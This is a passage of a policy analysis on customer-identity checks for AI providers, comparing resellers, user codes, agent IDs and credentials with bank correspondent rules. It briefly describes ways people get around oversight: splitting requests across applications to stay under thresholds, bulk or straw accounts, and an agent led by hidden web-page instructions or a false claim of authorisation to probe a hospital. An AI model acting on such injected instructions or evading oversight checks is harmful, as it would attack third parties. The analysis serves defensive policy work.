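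Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company still applies the 30-day minimum to its strongest models on every cloud platform. Anthropic argues that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a filter that checks each prompt and then discards it would miss the pattern. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that Anthropic designed after talks with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, and Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins. Any warning goes to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee has to read the logs or the warnings.

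Sending warnings to the customer should work well when the customer is a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it would work badly with a reseller that profits from its worst users, because the reseller would have a reason to ignore them. Anthropic says its real-time filters and its power to enforce its rules still apply to all traffic, which limits the danger. Even so, it should offer this arrangement only to customers it has checked thoroughly.

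Aggregators appear to ask customers for less information. OpenRouter, for example, may ask a new user for an email address or other contact details. It accepts cryptocurrency and lets a customer buy up to $25,000 of credit at a time. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* bar customers from using models that the developer has closed to their country or organisation, and require them to supply information showing that they comply if OpenRouter asks. OpenRouter may cut off a user at a developer's request. It tries to tell developers which country a request came from but warns that it can't always do so accurately.

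Apart from some temporary processing, OpenRouter doesn't store prompts unless the customer chooses a feature that stores them. So if a developer reports a suspicious customer, OpenRouter may be able to close the account but have no prompts to show what the customer did. Its *Enterprise Access Agreement*, the contract for larger customers, lets them offer the service to their own customers but forbids them to "resell" it. Presumably this means a company may build an application on OpenRouter but may not sell bare access to the models, though a transfer station could easily describe itself as an application.

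### Contract terms and user codes

Developers and resellers rely heavily on contract terms that each business passes on to the next. For example, OpenRouter's customers must follow each developer's rules and make their own customers follow them too. These terms cost almost nothing and give everyone in the chain a clear right to close an account. But they only influence businesses that care about losing their accounts, and transfer stations expect to lose accounts regularly.

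European regulators have faced a similar weakness in the AI Act, which lets companies avoid its strictest duties if they don't intend their system for high-risk uses. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of service won't be enough to avoid those duties if the company's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A know-your-customer law could take the same approach and require resellers to do more than forbid barred users in their terms.

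An application can also attach a code to each request so the provider can tell which requests come from the same user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends making the code by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which scrambles it the same way every time. OpenAI can then recognise a user without learning their name.

If an application repeatedly sends requests that OpenAI's software rates as high-risk, OpenAI warns the company behind it. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the whole company from using the model. If the company supplies user codes, OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole company. It blocks individuals mainly for suspicious work in biology and chemistry.

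OpenAI says it can't currently unblock a code, so if an honest user is blocked by mistake, the application would have to give them a new one. The application also has to stop blocked users from opening another account. OpenAI has therefore left the identity check to the application, and if the application requires only an email address, a blocked user can return within minutes.

OpenAI doesn't require these codes, but they can already pass through several intermediaries. Vercel, which routes requests to many models, forwards the codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This works even when a platform such as Bedrock or Azure serves the model, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

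A user code is only the application's claim that several requests came from one person. A transfer station could invent a new code for every request. The same person may also have different codes in different applications, which makes it easier to hide heavy use by splitting it among them. Suppose a provider investigates users who send more than 10,000 requests a month. A distiller who sends 5,000 requests a month through each of 12 applications makes 60,000 in total, but none of the 12 codes reaches the limit.

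Requiring the codes would still be worthwhile. An honest application operator would need little new software, while a dishonest one would have to fake thousands of believable users. If nearly every code appeared only once, the provider would have good reason to ask the reseller for its records.

### How banks judge other banks

Banks have long served the customers of other banks. A small bank in Fiji that wants to send US dollars abroad usually needs an account at a larger bank, perhaps in New York. The New York bank, called its correspondent, handles payments for Fijian shops and families it has never met.

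The international standards require the New York bank to assess the Fijian bank, but not to check each of those people. It must look at the Fijian bank's business and reputation, how well its government supervises it, and how good its controls against money laundering are. A senior manager must approve the relationship. The New York bank may not deal with a shell bank, one that has no physical presence anywhere and no supervised parent company.

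The rules are stricter when the Fijian bank's customers can use the New York account directly. The correspondent must then satisfy itself that the Fijian bank has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. An aggregator that forwards prompts is closer to this arrangement than to ordinary correspondent banking, because its users operate the model themselves. A developer could therefore reasonably ask an aggregator to show how it checks users and to provide a particular user's details when needed, without collecting every user's passport itself.

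International payments also carry the names of the sender and recipient, much as a request to a model can carry a user code, but some banks removed these names. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion, partly because it had hidden sanctioned customers from the American banks that processed its payments. A label on a payment is useful only if the intermediary is honest or has a lot to lose by lying.

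Under the Patriot Act of 2001, the US government can demand records from a foreign bank that has an account at an American bank. If the foreign bank neither complies nor challenges the demand in court, the government can order the American bank to end the relationship within ten business days. A similar power over foreign resellers would be useful, because the American developer could withdraw its models even if the reseller ignored American courts.

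Danske Bank's Estonian branch could still make dollar payments after one of the banks handling them cut it off. About €200 billion passed through the branch for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious. JPMorgan stopped handling the branch's dollar payments in 2013, but Deutsche Bank and Bank of America continued until 2015. New York's financial regulator later fined Deutsche Bank $150 million, partly over its dealings with the branch. Similarly, a reseller dropped by one careful AI developer might keep selling access by switching to a competitor's model.

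### Why banks left whole regions

Correspondent banks have also dropped many honest customers. The number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew, according to economists at the Bank for International Settlements. Banks withdrew most from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. Several small countries in the Pacific and the Caribbean came close to losing their links to the dollar system.

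A simple example with invented numbers shows why AI developers might do the same. Suppose a small reseller earns a developer $40,000 a year in profit. Checking the reseller costs $25,000, and there is a 1 in 500 chance that it causes a $10 million penalty. The expected cost is

$25,000 + ($10,000,000 ÷ 500) = $45,000.

The developer would drop the reseller, even though 499 of every 500 such resellers cause no trouble. A cloud platform that earned the developer $4 million a year would be worth keeping even if its checks were no better. Heavy liability could therefore push AI sales towards a few large platforms and out of countries where local firms mostly buy through small resellers.

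Making developers strictly liable for everything resellers' customers do is therefore a poor choice. A better rule would make a developer liable if it kept supplying a reseller it had good reason to doubt, such as one that charged far below the official rate, supplied user codes that looked invented, or refused to identify a suspicious user. A developer that asked for records and acted on what it found would be protected. If a small reseller couldn't answer every question, the developer could limit it to models without the riskiest capabilities instead of cutting it off.

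A licensing system could take some of this work off developers. An agency would inspect resellers and publish a list of approved ones, so ten developers wouldn't each have to examine the same company. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would instead have made American cloud companies supervise their foreign resellers. The companies would have had to make sure that each reseller ran a programme to identify customers, and drop any reseller that didn't.

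Licensing makes more sense for companies that sell bare access to powerful models or pass on capabilities that the developer restricts than for every small business with a chatbot on its website, where it would be excessive. Inspectors should also use test customers, since a reseller can have a good written policy that its staff ignore.

### An agent can have good papers and bad instructions

With agents, the intermediary may be software. Suppose Maria verifies her identity with an AI provider using her passport and tells an agent to set up an online shop. The agent opens an account with a web host, buys a list of suppliers and hires another company's agent to write advertisements. The second agent hires a third to test whether the shop's website is secure.

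The web host may know that Maria's card paid the bill, but it probably doesn't know whether she chose the purchase, a thief was using her login, or the agent had followed hidden instructions on a web page. The third agent may have no information about Maria. If it attacks someone else's website, her verified passport gives investigators a starting point but doesn't show who directed the attack.

Many agents currently act by using their owner's login, so a website can't distinguish them from the owner. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. The owner would log in and approve what the agent may do, and the agent would receive a digital token that names both of them. If the agent misbehaved, the website could see that software had acted for the owner and could cancel the agent's permission without closing the owner's account.

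In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues say such a system should let other businesses verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the action. Much of the technology is familiar. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, already lets people give a scheduling application access to their calendar without sharing their password.

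Delegation works less well when Maria is a front for somebody else. The token shows that Maria authorised the agent, but it doesn't show that a stranger paid her to do so. Someone who wants to hide their identity will find a willing person to approve the agent, just as they might use a straw buyer to open an account.

### Naming the agent

An OAuth token also doesn't link an agent's actions at one business to its actions at another, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) therefore argues for separate agent IDs. If every agent in Maria's chain had to pass on the ID of the agent that hired it, investigators could trace the attack back to her account.

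Chan and colleagues had developed the idea in two earlier papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares them to the number of a Boeing 747, which identifies one aircraft and gives some information about its type. The ID would belong to one running copy of a model, such as a single chat session, because the same model can serve an honest user and a criminal at the same time. A fingerprint of the model's parameters wouldn't be enough because every agent built from the same release shares it, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out.

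An agent ID helps only if whoever the agent deals with asks for it. Attackers who run agents on their own machines will leave the ID out unless businesses they need insist on it. A marketplace that deals only with agents could refuse those without one, but an ordinary website can't easily do this because people and older software without IDs also visit it. Thieves could also steal IDs, and an ID that reveals who owns an agent could help criminals find targets.

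### Signed purchases

Payment companies have a strong reason to solve part of this problem, since someone has to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies. Under AP2, the user signs a mandate, and software ties it to the details of the purchase. If the agent then tries to buy something else, the signature no longer matches.

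That month, OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which gives agents a standard way to go through a shop's checkout. They introduced it with American sellers on Etsy. Visa followed in October with a protocol that lets merchants tell approved agents from unwanted bots.

A genuine signature can still cause trouble if an agent uses it twice. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes work by Lan and colleagues that makes AP2's permissions usable only once. It also proposes keeping a record of what each person or agent in an organisation may do, and reserving money before a purchase goes ahead. Suppose Maria's agent may spend $1,000, and five helpers each ask to spend $400 at the same moment. If the system checks each request against the full $1,000, it approves all five, for a total of $2,000. If it reserves the money for each request first, it approves only two.

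These schemes show that someone authorised a payment, but they reveal little about what the buyer will do with the purchase, which matters more to an AI provider. A criminal can sign a valid mandate to buy access to a model.

### Proving that a person stands behind an account

Some providers may want to limit the number of accounts per person without learning their users' names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that would allow this. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person to whom it hasn't already given a credential. The holder can then prove this to a website without revealing who they are. A person could also lend their credential to an agent to show that the agent acts for a real person.

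Such a credential would be most useful against sellers who open accounts in bulk. If an AI provider allowed one account per credential, the Alibaba campaign would have required roughly 25,000 credentials. But the limit of one credential per person applies separately to each issuer. If each recruit could get credentials from four issuers that didn't compare records, about 6,250 recruits would have been enough.

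The privacy that makes these credentials attractive also prevents a provider from checking a person against a sanctions list, telling whether they work for a Chinese company or giving the police their name. The credentials are therefore better suited to enforcing a general limit on accounts than to controlling access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Some existing systems try to verify that each user is a distinct human. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes Idena, a blockchain whose participants take tests meant to be hard for computers, so that nobody can pose as many people. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises, and the black market in its scans shows that people will sell their proof of being human.

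| Scheme | What it can show | What it leaves open | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| User code | Which requests an application attributes to one user | Who the user is, and whether the application is honest | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accept codes; OpenAI doesn't require them |
| Delegation token | Which person let an agent act, and within what limits | Whether that person is a front | OAuth is common, but many agents still use their owner's login |
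| Agent ID | Which agent acted and who is responsible for it | What the user intended, and whether someone stole the ID | Mostly proposals |
| Payment mandate | That the user approved a purchase | What the purchase is for | Google's AP2 had more than 60 backers at launch |
| Personhood credential | That the holder is a real person, counted once by that issuer | Name, employer, and who gives the instructions | World and smaller projects; Anthropic and OpenAI use identity documents |

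### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company buys access to Claude through Bedrock and builds a security application on it. A user signs up and asks the application's agent to look for a way into a hospital's patient records, falsely claiming that the hospital has hired him to test its defences.

| Who | What they know | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Application builder | The user's account, payment, stated purpose and earlier tasks | Ask the hospital for confirmation, or block this user |
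| AWS | The application's account, its prompts and perhaps a user code | Question or suspend the application |
| Anthropic | What Claude can do, and which kinds of request are dangerous | Train Claude to refuse, filter requests or withdraw the model |
| The agent | Its instructions and the results of each step | Refuse, or ask for proof of permission |
| Hospital | That someone is probing its network, and that it didn't order a test | Block the traffic and report it |

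The application builder is the only seller that can easily check whether the customer has permission for the test, by phoning the hospital. The companies above it have more power over access but can't use it as precisely. AWS could suspend the application, but that would also cut off customers who have permission for their tests. Anthropic's broadest option is to withdraw the model, as it did in June 2026. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that AWS said then that Anthropic had asked it to end access for "all users in all regions".

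A law that required only Anthropic to check customers would give the job to a company that has never dealt with the application's user. The application builder should confirm that a user has permission to attack a system before allowing it, and Anthropic should require this of every business that offers its models' hacking capabilities. AWS could then enforce this by asking for the confirmation whenever it sees an attack in the prompts.

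The user might also tell the agent to pass the work to a second agent, which runs an open-weight model on a rented server. From then on, AWS and Anthropic see nothing, and the application builder sees at most the results that come back. If the hospital reports the attack, the company that rents out the server can still switch it off.

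## What do customer checks cost honest users?

Most honest users would lose a few minutes and some privacy to a customer check, but a minority would lose much more. A thief may steal their documents, the provider may refuse their country's passport, or they may be in danger if anyone learns what they asked a model. Checking only the people who want the riskiest capabilities would spare most users these problems, and would probably help them more than any other remedy.

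### What vendors keep and thieves take

AI companies usually have a specialist vendor handle identity documents, so users have to trust that vendor too. The table compares three such vendors, using Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026), Entrust's US policy (2025) and Ping Identity's default settings.

| Vendor | What it keeps | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, for some client companies | Face scans | Three years, or two for Colorado residents |
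| Persona's Relay service, which confirms a single fact such as age | Personal data | Until the check is complete |
| Entrust, US users | Face and voice data | 365 days |
| Entrust, US users | Photos and videos | Three years |
| Ping Identity, by default | Images and personal details | 30 minutes |

Persona's policy doesn't cover cases where the client controls the data, and Anthropic says it sets the rules for Claude users' documents itself. Anthropic's help page gives no deadline for deleting them. Entrust may keep photos for three years even if the person refuses to have their face analysed.

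The largest known theft from such a vendor became public in September 2026, when KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a cybercrime news site, found criminals selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The site traced the scans to IDScan, which checks licences for car-rental companies, cannabis shops and other businesses. Most of these checks took place at a counter rather than online, but storing the scans carries the same risk.

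IDScan told Illinois authorities that hackers had access from 1 April to 2 September and that 13 to 15 million people were affected (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The hackers offered 153 million scans (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). Both numbers can be right only if the hackers had about ten scans per person, which seems high, and IDScan did not say how it reached its estimate. Smalley also reports that IDScan told search engines not to list the page with its first public notice.

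A 30-day deletion deadline would have protected older scans, but not those collected during a long intrusion. The reporter's own scan dated from June 2025. If the hackers first got in the following April, IDScan had kept it for about ten months, and the deadline would have had it deleted before then. But the sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year, and their site added nearly 400,000 licences in a single day. IDScan says it performs more than 21 million checks a month. Even with a 30-day deadline, an intruder who stayed for five months could have copied up to six months' worth, or 126 million checks, because a month of scans would already have been stored when the intruder got in. Deleting scans within minutes would protect old ones better, but only better security can stop an intruder from copying each new scan as it arrives.

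Vendors can also be slow to notice intruders. Sumsub, another identity vendor, discovered in January 2026 that someone had broken into a support system in July 2024, though it says the intruder reached no identity documents. The size of some leaks is disputed. Bîzgă (2026) reports in *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* that researchers found an open database of about a billion records from 26 countries and attributed it to the vendor IDMerit. IDMerit disputes the report, according to Biometric Update.

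About 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord may have had photos of their IDs exposed in 2025, according to The Record. A vendor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. *Discord Data Breach* (Stahie, 2025) reports that Discord blamed a company called 5CA, which denies that hackers entered its systems. The case shows that offering appeals, one of the usual remedies, conflicts with another, deleting documents, because an appeal is easier to review if someone has kept the document. A provider could keep images for a short appeal period, perhaps 30 days, and ask anyone who appeals later to show the document again. When Discord later tested the identity-verification service Persona, the retention limit was seven days, according to Fortune (2026).

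### People without the right papers

Some 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. That is down from more than a billion in 2017. Many are children whose births nobody registered, so far fewer are adults who want an AI account and can't prove who they are. In the United States, researchers at the University of Maryland estimated that about 21 million citizens of voting age had no current driving licence, but only 2.6 million had no government photo ID. The second figure is more relevant because Anthropic and OpenAI accept passports and state identity cards as well as driving licences.

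Some honest users have identity documents that a provider won't accept. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries" without naming the exceptions. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits identity checks to documents from countries it supports, and Belarus isn't on OpenAI's published list of countries where its API is available. OpenAI may therefore reject the passport of a Belarusian dissident living in Lithuania. Belarus also stopped renewing passports at its embassies in 2023, and OpenAI refuses expired documents. OpenAI does accept residence permits, so she might be able to use a Lithuanian one, but someone still waiting for asylum might have neither a residence permit nor a passport that OpenAI accepts.

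OpenAI's help page now says that a person can verify only one account or organisation, and it doesn't mention the 90-day interval in the earlier rule. This limit is stricter on sellers of bulk accounts, but a freelancer who sets up systems for three small firms could verify only one of the firms.

People who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had, so failing harms them much less than losing the account would. Checking fewer people also reduces the number of failures. The best document checker in the US government's test had a 3 percent error rate. At that rate, a provider that checked only 20,000 high-risk customers would wrongly reject about 630 on the first try, few enough for a person to review each case.

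An employer or university could also vouch for someone without identity documents. Such vouching needs care, because distillers have already exploited Anthropic's educational accounts and security research programmes.

### Reasons to stay unnamed

A journalist may ask a model to summarise leaked files, and a verified account would help an investigator connect the journalist to the leak. A dissident may want help with a leaflet that is illegal in their home country. A patient may ask about an abortion, HIV or an addiction and fear that an employer or relative will find out. A stolen ID scan can also reveal the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

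Paying customers have often given up some anonymity already, because a bank card carries a name. An identity check takes more anonymity from people who use a free service with only an email address or phone number. Checks may also change what people ask. After Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by a fifth or more, according to a study by Jonathon Penney. Reading those articles was legal, and most of the people who stopped were presumably harmless.

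Promises to delete chats don't fully protect users' privacy. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. The order lasted until September. A provider that had never collected users' names would have had less information about them to preserve.

Users could instead prove a single fact without revealing their identity. A government office separately scrambles each entry on a person's digital ID (name, birth date, "over 18") and signs the scrambled list. To prove she is over 18, a user sends a website the signed list and the key to that entry. The website can confirm that the entry matches the list and that the signature is genuine, but her name stays scrambled. Two websites could still recognise her by comparing the lists, so some systems give each website a different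 list. Others use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

This works well for age, and it could work for showing that someone works at a licensed laboratory if laboratories issued a credential for it. Like a personhood credential, such a credential would let straw buyers through and leave the provider with no name to give the police. But the issuer could keep the holder's name and reveal it only under a court order. A breach at the provider would then expose no names, though a dissident would have to trust both the issuer and the court.

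Few people can use such proofs with AI companies yet. Close to 3 billion people lack a digital ID, and both Anthropic and OpenAI refuse digital IDs in their current checks. Persona's Relay offers a partial substitute. The user uploads an ordinary document, and the business receives only the result of the check. Persona says it deletes the rest, but the user can't verify this.

### What American courts have said

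The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from asking users for passports. A law that required them to ask would have to survive a First Amendment challenge in court.

The Supreme Court favoured anonymity in older cases. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because many would be afraid to ask. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), it protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets.

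The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), upholding a Texas law by six votes to three. The law requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court reasoned that states may keep such material from children, and that checking adults' ages is an ordinary way to do so. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan's dissent argued for strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method worked as well.

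The decision gives only limited support to the case for customer checks. It concerned checks of age, not names, and the Texas law bars those who do the checking from keeping identifying information, whereas a bank-style duty would require them to keep it. The Court also did not approve checks for every kind of speech. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce an age-verification law for social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

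A duty to identify everyone who uses a chatbot would therefore be hard to defend, since people mostly use chatbots for lawful reading and writing. Limiting the duty to customers who want help breaking into computers or working with pathogens would make it easier to defend.

Many adults avoid identity checks even for lawful activities. David Lang and colleagues studied searches in states that adopted age checks for pornography. Searches for the largest compliant website fell by 51 percent, while searches for the largest non-compliant one rose by 48 percent. The laws evidently pushed some adults towards a less careful website.

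### Accounts closed by mistake

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11 percent of appeals succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3 percent of appeals (Anthropic's previous report, 2026). In late 2024, 4 percent of appeals succeeded (Anthropic, 2025).

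The 42,000 reversals are good evidence that Anthropic has banned many honest users, though it may have reversed a few bans out of leniency. They make up only 0.4 percent of all bans. If the people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is almost certainly too high, because honest users have more reason to appeal than the operators of bulk fake accounts. But 42,000 may be too low, because some honest users give up and Anthropic may wrongly reject some appeals.

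These figures cover bans for every reason, so they don't show how many mistakes came from identity or location checks. Anthropic could publish a breakdown by reason without helping anyone evade a ban.

Some people clearly regain access through Anthropic's appeals, but Anthropic promises only to reply as soon as it can. For a programmer whose work depends on Claude, a correct decision after six weeks may be too late. OpenAI says it can't manually override a verification result or explain a particular decision, although it offers retries or appeals in some cases. Appeals help users more if a human reviewer can change the result within a fixed time and tell the user what went wrong. The provider could do this without revealing its detection methods.

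### Researchers and small firms

Trusted access favours people backed by an institution. The first organisations to receive Claude Mythos Preview included Apple, Google and Microsoft. They also included the Linux Foundation, which gave open-source software some representation, but independent researchers could not apply with proof of identity alone. The June 2026 directive also barred foreign researchers, regardless of their record. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many researchers it has turned away.

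Compliance also costs small firms proportionally more. In a 2020 study of 11 American banks, GAO found that anti-money-laundering rules cost each of the three smallest about 2 percent of its operating expenses, and each of the three largest less than 1 percent. The gap could be wider in AI. If the staff and legal advice for a basic programme cost $300,000 a year, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a start-up with $3 million in annual revenue, and about a thousandth of a percent of the $33 billion that Anthropic took in during nine months of 2026.

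The document checks themselves are affordable, since the payments company Stripe sells them for $1.50 each. Lawmakers could reduce the remaining burden by exempting small firms, but this would give transfer stations a reason to split into small firms. An exemption for any company that doesn't sell the riskiest capabilities would be harder to abuse.

### What banks spend and recover

Banks show how expensive a universal duty can become. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, put the worldwide cost of complying with financial-crime rules at $206 billion in 2023. That covers more than checking customers. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion a year and that governments seized or froze perhaps 0.2 percent of it, or

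$1.6 trillion × 0.002 = $3.2 billion.

On these figures, the world spends about $64 for each dollar it recovers. Europol estimated that authorities in the European Union confiscated a higher share of criminal proceeds, 1.1 percent. At that rate worldwide, the cost would be about $12 per dollar recovered. Ronald Pol, a researcher who calls anti-money-laundering policy perhaps the world's least effective policy experiment, puts the ratio of spending to recoveries above 100 to 1.

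These ratios are all shaky. Nobody knows how much money criminals make, the cost estimate comes from a survey by a company that profits from compliance, and the calculations above mix figures from different years. More importantly, recovered money is only part of the benefit. The rules may deter some crime, and bank records help convict people whose money the government never finds.

Investigators and banks also disagree about how useful suspicious activity reports are. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of reports. If that rate held across all 19 banks, roughly 1 alert in 600 led to a follow-up. But investigators can search the reports without telling the bank, and the Government Accountability Office estimated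 that 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used them in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

An AI provider's checks recover no money, so they are worth their cost only if they prevent enough harm. Suppose a provider checks 20,000 high-risk customers a year. Documents at $1.50 per customer would cost $30,000, and staff might bring the total to $500,000. If a serious attack does $10 million of damage, the programme breaks even by preventing one every 20 years. Checking a million customers a year would cost $1.5 million for the documents alone, and most of the extra money would be spent on people who had never asked for anything dangerous.

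## What forms could a duty take, and what speaks for each?

Proposals range from a passport check for every user to no duty at all. They differ mainly in what triggers the duty, which may be opening an account, asking for a dangerous capability, behaving suspiciously or causing harm. Few proposals name both an enforcer and a penalty, so the table fills the gaps with the most likely choice.

| Design | Trigger | What the provider must do | Who enforces it | Penalty | Easiest way it fails |
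|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check for everyone | Opening an account | Verify a document or company registration | A regulator | Fines | A recruited person passes with genuine papers |
| Check above a threshold | Use of a listed capability, or heavy use | Verify identity, owner and purpose | The Commerce Department | Fines | Customers split their use, or the threshold goes out of date |
| Vetted access | A request for a restricted capability | Confirm the customer's profession and sponsor | Providers and sponsors, perhaps with a federal agency | Loss of access, sometimes for a whole institution | An insider or a front institution |
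| Duty to act on red flags | A listed sign in the customer's use | Question, limit or stop the customer | A regulator | Fines for ignoring the sign | The customer behaves normally |
| Reports and shared ban lists | Suspected crime or a closed account | Tell an agency and warn other providers | The agency that receives the reports | Fines for not reporting | The provider avoids looking, or the customer returns under a new name |
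| Negligence with a safe harbour | Harm to a victim | Take reasonable care, or the listed precautions | Courts | Damages | The victim can't trace the attack to a model |
| No duty | None | Nothing, while governments pay for better defences | Nobody | None | Defenders repair their systems too slowly |

A law could combine several of these, as US bank rules do.

### Checking everyone

The loudest calls for universal identity checks come from companies that sell them. *LLM Compliance*, by the identity vendor Socure, argues that a provider can find out who holds an account even though it can't know how the account will be used. Prove, another vendor, points to the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Under a universal rule, nobody has to guess which customers look risky, and a blocked customer can't move to a provider that skips the check. But the rule burdens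 millions of people who never wanted anything dangerous, and straw buyers still pass the check.

Americans have rejected a broad rule of this kind before. In December 1998 bank regulators proposed a "Know Your Customer" rule that would have required banks to work out each customer's normal transactions and report departures from them. The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against it. One regulator alone received about 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and the agencies withdrew the proposal in March 1999. Congress made banks verify every customer's identity only after the attacks of September 2001. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a bank, so civil-liberties groups would have a stronger case against monitoring every AI account.

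*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a broad rule that would check agents instead of people. Any agent that takes economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered legal entity, called an "A-corp", and businesses would have to check the agent's credentials. A person shopping online would face no new check, but their agent would. A narrower version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Both versions spare human users new checks, but an agent could avoid its own check by posing as a person.

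### Where to set a threshold

A provider could check only customers who use a model heavily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's framework, which includes know-your-customer screening for "users with high output needs". Checking only heavy users would miss someone who spread requests over thousands of accounts to train another model on the outputs, and anyone who needed only a few answers about a pathogen.

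The computation used to train a model is a poor trigger too. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would require transparency and incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But a model can make up for less training by making many attempts at each question. In an example from Ansari, an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once may need only 10²⁴ in a model that tries repeatedly. The second model would be as capable but fall well below the bill's threshold. The bill sets higher tiers by the developer's revenue and spending, which are sensible criteria for requiring expensive audits but not for deciding which customers should prove their identity.

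A capability threshold fits the purpose better. Testers would give each new model the same tasks, such as breaking into a set of practice networks, and providers would have to check the customers of any model that solved enough of them. The threshold would be hard to keep up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise compute thresholds, using capability tests to decide when to change the number. It notes that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval.

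Even a quick panel may be too slow. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If a regulator took nine months to add a new ability to its list, anyone could download a model with that ability before the checks began. Lawmakers could avoid the delay by requiring tests before release and applying the check automatically to any model that scores above the threshold. Someone other than the developer should run the tests, since the developer would profit from a low score.

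The check should also lapse once open-weight models can do the same tasks equally well. Otherwise the list would only grow, and honest customers would have to prove their identity to use abilities that anyone could get without doing so.

### Vetted access for professionals

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety and security proposes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that models generally refuse risky virology requests, but that researchers with a legitimate need be able to get access through customer checks.

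*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) sets out such a scheme for AI tools used in biology. A researcher applies through a university or laboratory, which confirms who they are and vouches for the project. The provider keeps a list of trusted institutions and demands more oversight for riskier tools. It then compares what the researcher produces with the stated project. A design that resembles a flu virus would be easier to explain for someone developing an influenza vaccine than for someone who claimed to study mitochondria. A human reviews the case before the provider suspends anyone.

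The scheme needs no new law, because the main penalty is losing access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for bad users could lose access for all its scientists. That gives it a strong reason to vet people carefully, but also a reason to hide problems and turn away outsiders. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers, but the sponsor would take on risk and gain little. A provider could reduce that risk by promising not to punish institutions that promptly report their own cases. Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution and that a genuine scientist could misuse the tools slowly and carefully.

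Vetting works less well in cybersecurity, where many capable researchers are not affiliated with an institution. OpenAI plans to reach smaller infrastructure companies through intermediaries such as security vendors and industry bodies, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Lawfare contrasts this with Anthropic's much smaller group of partners, but finds that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences where they are most needed. Axios describes security vendors and researchers scrambling for access that only the AI companies can grant. Aspen Digital calls for public rules on who is eligible. With such rules, a rejected firm could at least see which requirements it did not meet.

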